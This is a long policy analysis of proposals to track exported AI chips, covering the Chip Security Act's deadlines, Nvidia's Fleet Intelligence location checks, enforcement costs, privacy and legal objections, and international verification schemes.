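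The new trigger is stricter when a chip stops sending signals. Under the old wording, a company that received no signal had nothing to report, because silence is not credible information about where the chip is. Now the missing signal could itself trigger the duty to report. The new trigger is looser about undisclosed resales outside China. If the hypothetical hosting firm in Singapore sold its 1,000 chips to a company in Thailand without telling anyone, the old duty would have applied as soon as the exporter found out. The new duty might not apply, since a landmark server would confirm that the chips were not in China.

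That difference matters little for export controls but a good deal for fallback tracking, which has to identify who holds a chip even when it stays in a friendly country.

The power to keep a record could partly make up for this. The Act allows but does not require Commerce to verify the ownership and location of chips that have gone abroad and to list the location and current user of each one. Commerce could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding exported chips, whereas the 2025 draft let it demand information only from licence holders. If Commerce used this power fully, it would have a register of holdings for exported data-centre chips, possibly including ones that left the country before the law. If it did not use the power, it would have only a set of separate checks run by exporters.

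The rule would cover legacy chips better than most proposals because it counts transfers to a new user inside a foreign country. An old chip in Malaysia, for example, would come under the rule when its owner sold it. In effect this is registration at resale, so it would miss owners who keep their chips.

### How long it would take

If the president signed the law on 31 December 2026, the deadlines in the June amendment would fall as follows.

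| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the methods Commerce plans to use | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, with the requirement in force | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger methods | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
| Rule requiring stronger methods, if Commerce wants one | Two years after that assessment | 31 December 2030 |

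The original bill gave Commerce 180 days for the basic requirement, and the July 2025 draft extended this to a year. Rehman notes that these are maximums, so Commerce could move faster. If it took the full year, though, the world's stock of AI chips would more than double in that time at the recent rate of growth. Many of the new chips would leave the United States before any exporter had to fit them with a mechanism.

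Two other clauses could weaken the requirement. The June amendment calls for reliable verification only as far as it is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress, so Commerce could require little if it recommended little. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, which Rehman quotes, called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce could also waive any part of the Act if it decided that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness, that they did not serve national security, and that its other export powers could not deal with competition from untracked foreign chips. To do so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative case.

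### Where the bill stands

Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with seven cosponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42–0 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). The Super Micro smuggling indictment a week earlier had given the bill new urgency (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

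Since then its supporters have tried to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own NDAA (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Negotiators then had to agree on a single text. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the NDAA on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's was the last approval needed, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, and leaders expected to release the package within days.

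Two other bills would be included with it. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months and would address Chinese firms' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. The MATCH Act would restrict foreign sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

The Chip Security Act has a much better chance as part of the annual defence bill, the NDAA, than it would alone, because Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century. It is still not certain to survive, as Nvidia lobbied last year to have a similar export measure, the Gain AI Act, taken out of the defence bill. Both chambers also still have to pass the final text, and the president has to sign it.

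The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. If the Act is among them, Huizenga or another member would have to reintroduce it and the committees would have to start over, 19 months after the first attempt. BIS could still attach location conditions to individual export licences under its existing powers, but whether it did so would depend on the officials in charge at the time.

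### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software, which it described as opt-in, to help customers manage their data-centre fleets. The tool, now named Fleet Intelligence, lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several sites and can also indicate which country the chips are in.

Nvidia's monitoring programme had become less optional by early November 2026. Cloud providers in South-East Asia had to join it to qualify as official partners, according to a report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require the monitoring tool for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, such as Megaspeed) outside the United States.

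Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is free for customers (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It checks the identity and location of Nvidia products so that BIS can audit them (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). It combines signal delay with server readings to judge whether chips are at their authorised sites, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Even if each of those GPUs had the computing power of three H100s, they would make up less than 1% of the world's AI compute.

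The requirement targets the right kind of customer. At Megaspeed, the tool would presumably have shown within days which of the chips that Nvidia's auditors could not find were not reporting or were reporting from somewhere else. But Nvidia gave no start date, as Voltgrid News pointed out, and its main means of enforcement is probably to stop selling to a provider that refuses. That is a serious threat to a company planning to expand, a mild one to a company that has all the chips it wants, and no threat to a shell company set up to place one large order and disappear.

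Nvidia also announced a new chief compliance officer, who will report to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board. The remote-access rule that Nvidia has promised to apply worldwide dates from 16 November. The Commerce Department argued that without it, buyers could get round its restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries. Martin reports that the rule applies to Malaysia and Singapore. It is the only current American measure concerned with who is using a chip abroad, but it is aimed at customers from restricted countries and would not target a secretive developer from a permitted one.

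### Foster's account and the Senate hearing

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had privately assured him the Act's measures were technically possible. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). His account became public 18 days before Nvidia's announcement. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

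Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not answer the magazine's questions, so the account rests on the memory of one supporter of the bill. Nvidia's decision to require location checks makes it much more plausible. The two positions are also closer than they look. Checking which country a cooperative customer's chips are in is clearly feasible, because the software exists, but nobody has yet checked every exported chip at scale when owners are trying to cheat.

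Foster also said he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, but he has not published a text. If the bill covered chips inside the United States, it would go further towards a fallback than anything now before Congress, but it would depend on secure licensing hardware that is still years away.

On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Senators asked him about smuggling, Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang conceded to Scott that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion",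 a remark Transformer quoted at the time. At the hearing he maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

The admission settles whether smuggling happens, but not how much of it there is. The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). That session may be more useful for judging the Act, since Lutnick's department would write the rules and decide whether to keep the record.

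### Who would run the checks, and with what money

BIS has long been short of staff and money for this kind of work, and Transformer calls its resources "extremely constrained". The administration has asked Congress to give the agency $450 million for 2027, which would have to cover export licensing and enforcement for every controlled product, not just AI chips.

The highest estimate for the landmark server network is $12.5 million a year, or 2.8% of the request. Spread over a million exported chips, that is $12.50 per chip each year, for hardware that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

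Staffing is likely to be the bottleneck. At the usual replacement rate, about 4,500 of every million chips would fail each year and stop responding. Even if exporters resolved 90% of these cases before a report was due, BIS would receive about 450 reports a year of broken chips, mixed in with reports of stolen or smuggled ones. Some would require a visit, which the host government may have to approve. A fallback that tracked ten million chips, including domestic ones, would produce ten times as many reports.

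Outside auditors could do some of this work. Avellar and Grunewald suggested letting BIS accredit private auditors, and CSET wanted a third party certified by BIS to run the landmark servers. The Chip Security Act leaves room for both, since it does not specify who operates a "trusted landmark server" and lets Commerce accept certifications from any body it finds reliable.

Nvidia is currently the operator. This has advantages, because the company knows its own chips, already has the software running and can update it quickly. But it would be checking its own customers, and may have to drop any that fail. The hearing made that arrangement harder to defend, and Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight". Nvidia's tool is also built for its own chips, so AMD and cloud companies that design their own chips would need their own tools unless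 one independent operator served them all.

An independent operator still needs an income, and an auditor paid by the companies it audits has its own conflict of interest. BIS could avoid most of that conflict by charging exporters a flat fee per chip and assigning the auditors itself. The fee for the servers would be trivial at $12.50 a chip. Inspections would cost far more, and nobody has published a budget for them.

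### Measures outside the United States

No government outside the United States appears to require AI chips to confirm their location, or their owners to register them. The EU's rules apply to models and their providers. Malaysia announced in July 2025 that companies would need a permit to export, tranship or transit American-made high-performance AI chips, which gives its officials a record of the chips declared as leaving the country but not of those that stay. Singapore has charged three men with fraud in a case that reportedly involved chips going to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Such prosecutions can deter smugglers, but they begin after the chips have already been moved.

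Foreign companies will therefore mostly meet chip tracking through American law or Nvidia's sales conditions. The Chip Security Act would require Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries that restrict cross-border data transfers. Beijing objected to all three bills in July, when negotiators moved them towards inclusion in the defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

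### What a fallback would still lack

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the three bills, said that any chip leaving the United States should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". That is an accurate description of the Act's purpose, which is much narrower than overseeing AI training.

| What a fallback needs to know | Chip Security Act (June 2026 text) | Nvidia's requirement |
|---|---|---|
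| Who holds a chip abroad | Only if Commerce uses its power to keep a record | For non-US neoclouds |
| Which country it is in | Yes, for exported data-centre chips | For non-US neoclouds |
| Who holds a chip in the United States | Excluded | Not required |
| Where consumer cards are | Excluded | Not required |
| Who is renting the chip | Not covered | Separate remote-access checks |
| What the chip is training | Not covered | Not required |

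The largest gap is that the amendment does not apply to covered chips in the United States, which hosted about three quarters of the computing power in Pilz and colleagues' dataset of large clusters. Most of that computing power is in huge, visible sites for now. If developers spread a training run across small American data centres, the Act would not give officials the location or owner of any of the chips.

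If the thirteen hosting firms from the earlier example were all in Ohio, neither the Act nor Nvidia's requirement would apply to them. If they were all in Singapore, BIS could probably learn that the 13,000 chips were in the right country and belonged to thirteen known companies with clean records. Neither measure would show whether the chips were working on the same model, and BIS would have no reason to ask.

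The two measures could still make a fallback quicker to build. Landmark servers, a procedure for chips that stop responding, and a tested way of matching serial numbers to owners would work just as well for domestic chips. Fleet Intelligence already monitors the performance of customers' chips, so Nvidia might be able to add some information about use without installing anything new, though the audits it has announced cover only identity and location. Extending any of this to American owners would require a new law, which Congress would have to justify by the dangers of AI training rather than by smuggling.

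## Privacy, trade and sovereignty objections

A law that extended chip tracking to American owners would face objections that companies and governments have already raised against the narrower export bill. Nvidia argues that built-in controls would make its chips less secure. Chipmakers fear that foreign customers will buy elsewhere, and China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of building in hidden controls before any law called for them. The debate so far has mostly been about checking where exported chips are. A fallback would also need a register of small owners, and perhaps meters and licences, which several of the usual replies to these objections do not cover.

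### Backdoors and the Clipper Chip

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a 2025 blog post by the company's chief security officer, David Reber, argues against building kill switches into chips on security grounds. Nvidia chips run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. If every chip had a built-in kill switch, hackers and hostile states would look for it, and one discovery could endanger all those systems at once. Reber compares a kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car.

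Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while leaving the police a way to listen. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. During a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the call's key, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority could collect both halves, decrypt the block and use the call's key to decrypt the conversation. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep strong encryption while defeating police access. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, only one commercial phone included the chip.

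Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that a location check has little in common with the Clipper Chip, which was secret hardware built to make private messages readable. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that signal-delay software locates a chip to within about 50 miles and has no access to its calculations. A chip that fails the check also keeps working. The supporters seem right, and Reber comes close to agreeing when he writes that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

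The remaining disagreement is about whether the checks should be optional. A check that a smuggler can switch off without consequences is useless, so any effective scheme has to penalise owners who refuse it. Nvidia has now accepted this for foreign neoclouds, which *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as a shift from its past opposition to tighter controls. Some technical risk also remains, because software that answers outside messages on every server can have flaws. Owners could reduce that risk by having their own servers start the exchange, so that their firewalls never have to admit an unexpected message.

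The Action Fund overstates its case when it writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The wording it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring them, so Commerce could still try to require them under other powers. The Action Fund's reply also covers only the first row of the table below.

| Feature | What outsiders would learn | Could an outsider stop the chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-delay check | The chip's rough location and whether it is switched on | No |
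| Registry | The holder's name and address | No |
| Meter | How much work the chip has done | No |
| Signed workload report | Which software and data the owner used, if the auditor has copies to compare | No |
| Link limit | Very little | Not entirely, but a regulator could limit which chips work together |
| Licence or off-switch | Which owners have applied for renewal | Yes, by refusing to renew |

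Nvidia's objection applies in full to expiring licences, in the last row. Unlike a secret backdoor, an expiring licence is known to the chip's owner, but whoever controls the signing key can still stop the chips. Critics who suspect that location checks are a first step towards licences also have some evidence. When Representative Foster first described his plans in 2025, he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*. The Act left out the rule on unlicensed chips, and he now intends to bring it back in a separate bill.

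A registry is itself a security risk. Hoefer (2025) warns in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a tracking system could do more to broadcast sensitive locations than to protect them. This is a good argument against a database of addresses, because burglars could use a leaked list of small offices that hold hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips. It is a weak argument against a system that only places each chip within a 50-mile circle.

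### Sales lost and sales gained

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) argues that rushing complex and unproven features into law could damage worldwide trust in American chips. In July 2025, the association and other trade groups had asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee in writing for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation, according to Transformer.

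The industry's technical case has weakened. Nvidia's tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and the June 2026 text would let companies count their chips instead of adding anything to them. The Action Fund also objected to the trade groups' demand for testing at "global deployment scale", because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. A trial period like the one CSET recommends would avoid this problem. The industry can still fairly object that Nvidia has tested its tool only on its own chips and mostly with cooperative customers.

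The landmark servers would cost at most about $12.50 a year per exported chip, or $12.5 million a year for a million chips. Those chips would be worth about $31 billion, so if tracking put off one buyer in a thousand, sellers would lose about $31 million in sales. The economic case therefore depends mainly on how buyers react.

John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace's *Should the U.S. put location trackers on AI chips?* that potential purchasers would "rightly" be uncomfortable with the surveillance, and that making American technology harder to obtain gives China more reason to invest in its own. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would make American technology look like an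 instrument of the state. It is uncertain whether customers see much difference between company and government verification, since records from Nvidia's own programme already go to BIS audits.

Buyers who dislike tracking have few alternatives for now because Huawei's output is far behind Nvidia's. In China, Beijing's import restrictions are a bigger obstacle to sales than tracking. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The risk to American firms would grow if Chinese factories caught up, so the industry's fear of losing sales may be better founded for 2030 than for 2027.

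In June 2026 a group of companies in the industry wrote to congressional leaders predicting that location verification would bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions", according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Verification could let a government worried about smuggling approve sales to countries on good terms with both Washington and Beijing, which AI Frontiers calls "swing states". Otherwise, the government can only block sales to whole regions or accept that some chips will be smuggled.

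BIS has tried a version of this bargain. It made one class of approval for foreign data centres conditional on the applicant's ability to verify that chips had stayed in the intended country, and named signal delay as a possible method, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. The approval was part of the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which the Trump administration abandoned in May 2025, so there is little evidence of how well the bargain would have worked.

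The bargain is least convincing for China. Licences to sell chips there already require sellers to identify downstream users and prevent unauthorised remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls verifying end use inside China "structurally very difficult", because buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits. A location check would not detect either problem, because the chip would still be in China, as the licence allows.

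The trade argument has little bearing on fallback tracking. Access to new markets gives companies a reason to accept checks on exports, but an American university gains no new market by registering its chips. A domestic register would have to be justified on safety grounds or offer owners some other benefit, such as subsidised rack space.

### When the owner is a laboratory or a person

Privacy has played a small part in the debate because the export bill mostly affects companies that buy chips by the rack, and for them a register is another asset list. A register that also covered small holdings would include laboratories with four chips and occasionally someone with a server at home, whose entry would give their name and home address.

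Paperwork would also take small owners much more time per chip. Suppose every owner had to confirm their entries every 90 days, as often as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have governments update their lists, and each confirmation took two hours. Then 150 firms with 1,000 chips each would spend about 1,200 hours a year in total, while 18,800 owners holding the same 150,000 chips in groups of eight would spend about 150,000 hours, or an hour per chip. Under a lighter rule, small owners would report only when they buy, sell or scrap a chip.

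Hoefer also objects that the Chip Security Act would make lawful firms pay for the system and answer false alarms, while organised smugglers already know how to hide behind shell companies. Avellar and Grunewald answer that a check only has to make evasion more expensive, not impossible. That is a good defence of the scheme as a whole, but it does little for the owner of four chips on a slow broadband line, who would get more false alarms than a data centre and has no compliance department to deal with them.

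**Search powers.** No court appears to have ruled on a chip register, but the US Supreme Court considered a similar issue in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). It held that a workplace-safety inspector needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry, but can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that a neutral plan selected the business. A random draw from a chip register seems to be such a plan. Random selection, which makes the sampling statistically valid, would also make the inspections easier to defend in court.

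Demands for records have limits too. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police read hotel guest registers on the spot, because hotels could not have a neutral official review the demand before they faced a penalty. The Court said it had recognised only four industries whose long history of close regulation justifies looser rules: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a junkyard. Congress could try to add AI computing by regulating it closely, but a court might not accept that a university department had joined such an industry by buying a server. A small cloud company could probably insist on a review before handing over customer records, which would slow an investigation into a training run spread over thirteen firms.

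Chip meters in private homes would raise the hardest questions. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Naperville, Illinois, was conducting a search when its smart electricity meters collected data on each household's use every 15 minutes, because the pattern reveals what people do at home. The court found the search reasonable, partly because the city wanted the data to run its grid and not to prosecute anyone. It warned that shorter intervals or easier access for the police might change the result. A regulator would install chip meters to catch violations, so it could not rely on the city's best argument. A company would have a weaker privacy claim over its data centre than a resident would over a home.

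**Data retention.** A regulator has to keep transfer records for as long as the chip lasts, because one gap breaks the chain of owners. Timing readings are useful for some months, since a sudden change in delay can show that a chip has moved. After that, the regulator could delete them and keep only a note that the chip passed the check. In the European Union, a record that links a chip to a named person would be personal data, which organisations generally may not keep longer than its purpose requires.

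Privacy risk is lowest when no location data is collected. CNAS (2025) recommended software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China without disclosing where it is. This suits export controls well but is less useful for a fallback, which has to find chip holders in permitted countries, although CNAS also suggested that BIS require notice when a controlled chip abroad changes owner.

American gun law offers another way to limit a central record. Since 1986, federal law has barred the government from using dealers' records to build a central register of ordinary gun owners. Dealers keep the records themselves, and when the police recover a gun, officials trace it from the manufacturer to the dealer who sold it. Chip sellers could keep their records in the same way. But a trace starts from the serial number of a particular item. An official who suspects a hidden training run has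 no serial number and needs to find out who holds many chips, which is slow, if possible at all, when the records are scattered among sellers.

In response to fears of state surveillance, the Action Fund says that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only after finding credible evidence of diversion. This fits earlier drafts better than the June 2026 text, which would let Commerce demand information from companies and keep its own list of chips abroad. The Action Fund also notes that chip operators already collect more revealing data, such as each GPU's power readings. But customers can change suppliers more easily than they can change governments, and unlike suppliers, governments can imprison people.

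Surveillance would also tend to spread as regulators tried to cover smaller holdings. Barnett suggests that governments might ask internet providers to look for traffic patterns that could indicate distributed training. Enforcing limits on research could mean keeping track of AI researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Barnett proposes these measures for a world where governments have decided to halt frontier development, not as ordinary policy. But in a country without independent courts, the same tools would give officials a list of everyone able to train an AI model outside their control.

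Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and concentrate power. Their main safeguard is to oversee only very large projects, and a register of small chip holdings would give that up. A legislature would therefore have good reason to require clear evidence that training had scattered across such holdings before creating the register.

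Owners can reasonably see a device that stops a chip working as a greater intrusion on their property than a duty to report the chip, just as car owners register their cars but still expect them to start. If chips stopped working when a licence expired, buying one would be more like leasing it, which would feel most unfair to people who bought their chips before the rule existed. Governments could avoid much of this objection by requiring licences only for new chips, but older chips would then stay outside the licensing system.

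### China's questions to Nvidia

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025, soon after the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The agency demanded documents about an alleged backdoor that could act as a remote kill switch, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that the backdoor existed, and Reber's blog post was part of its response.

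No American law required any such feature, but Congress had been discussing the Chip Security Act since May. According to Transformer, the bill had probably fuelled China's concerns, and Nvidia saw fears about backdoors and fears about tracking as the same commercial problem, a lack of trust among foreign customers. Beijing also had other motives, since it wants Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips and a security scare helps. So the episode is fairly good evidence that a rival government can use tracking proposals to its advantage, but weak evidence that the proposals change what customers buy.

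American conduct has not made it easier to reassure foreign governments. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in certain shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) names Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD among the manufacturers affected. The trackers were in the shipments, not inside the chips, and are quite different from a kill switch. But that distinction would probably do little to reassure a foreign official who had just been told that American chips contained nothing hidden.

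### Why one country's registry is hard to trust

The June 2026 text would give the United States a list of other countries' chips but leave out its own, although the United States hosts most of the world's large clusters. A foreign government would see at least three problems in joining such a system. The country keeping the list would learn how much computing power each partner had and which of its companies were buying more. That country could also leave its own secret holdings off the list, and nobody else could check. If the same system issued licences, it could stop other countries' chips from running during a dispute.

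Military sites are hard to inspect, even between friendly states. Barnett points out that a government unwilling to open its military data centres may also keep inspectors out of classified research programmes. This matters even if a site holds few chips, because a rival that cannot enter has no way to confirm that. Honest states need to prove they are hiding nothing, which is harder than counting what they have declared.

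The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers a partial answer. It lets members request inspections of suspected sites at short notice, but the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off its computers and limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which they choose at random. At a declared military cluster, guards could similarly cover the screens and network equipment while inspectors chose racks at random and checked the chips' signed identities against a list. However, no member requested one of these inspections under the treaty in its first 25 years, so governments may not use such a right when doing so would mean openly accusing another government.

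### What each side would have to reveal

The proposals for international arrangements ask for different amounts of openness.

| Arrangement | What a state would reveal | What it could keep private |
|---|---|---|
| National registries that share only chip identifiers | How many chips it has and their serial numbers | Owners' names and addresses |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, with access for inspectors | Holdings at or below that size |
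| Baker and colleagues | What its large AI data centres are doing, with evidence to support it | Models, data and code, if the confidential checks work |
| Aarne and Petrie | Its AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some chipmaking equipment, with random inspections | The content of its computations, and probably consumer cards |

Baker and colleagues look for ways a state could prove what it did without handing over its models. In one version, the state declares the training runs in a data centre and how much computing each one used. Sensors outside the chips record power use to give an independent estimate of the total computing. A small cluster that both sides have vetted and guard together then repeats randomly chosen parts of the declared work. If the results match and the declared runs account for the estimated total, little computing power remains for a hidden run. The inspectors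 would see only the outcome of the test, and the code and data would stay inside the guarded cluster.

Engineers would still have to build the sensors and tamper-proof enclosures, and researchers would still need ways to detect code written to fool the repeat runs. Methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing and staff interviews, also carry risks. Baker and colleagues note that states could abuse better lie-detection technology and that whistleblowers would need protection from their own governments. If a state refuses to cooperate, the others could treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

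Rival states that are asked to trust the same hardware have reason to ask who designed it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, recall long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They describe three ways to produce a guarantee processor (the extra chip that checks an AI chip's work) that rival states could accept.

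States could review an existing design together and demand a justification for every choice. This is the quickest option, but commercial designs may not be secure enough. Designing a new one jointly would take longer. If states did not trust each other enough for either option, two blocs could each make a processor to the same specification, and every device would contain both. The device would lock itself if the two outputs disagreed, so a backdoor in one processor would fail unless the other had it too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that such duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from perhaps 5% of the device to 10%.

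They also considered having each bloc build the tamper-proof case around the other's chips, which would give the builder a strong incentive to make the case secure. They rejected having each bloc build the other's processors, because one bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing system and use it to restrict the other's chips.

A factory could secretly change a sound design, so each bloc would keep staff at the factories, and independent laboratories would take apart a random sample of finished devices. Sampling one device in 1,000 would give about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of picking at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000, but only about a 10% chance for a batch of 100. A cheat trying to train a frontier model would need thousands of compromised devices and would probably get caught, but one trying to smuggle out a finished model might need only a single device. Aarne and Petrie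 would therefore also distribute the devices at random, so that nobody could be sure of buying compromised ones.

The scheme would still need a registry, partly so that other states would know whom to hold responsible for a violation. The registry would begin with a census of existing chips based on manufacturers' records. Aarne and Petrie favour a low size threshold because listing a chip costs little and makes it easier to add oversight later if small clusters prove more dangerous than expected. People worried about surveillance would object that a list so easy to extend can also grow without much debate.

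Privacy and sovereignty objections both arise when a rival state wants to check small private holdings. Foreign inspectors would be far harder to accept in a university laboratory or a private home than in a data centre. The 1998 American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a warrant when a private owner refuses entry. An international body could avoid many of these visits by drawing serial numbers at random and having each selected chip send a signed reply to landmark servers that both sides run. National officials would visit only the chips that failed this check. The rival government would learn how many of the sampled chips were roughly where the register placed them, but not who owned them. It would still have to trust the other state to have listed every chip.
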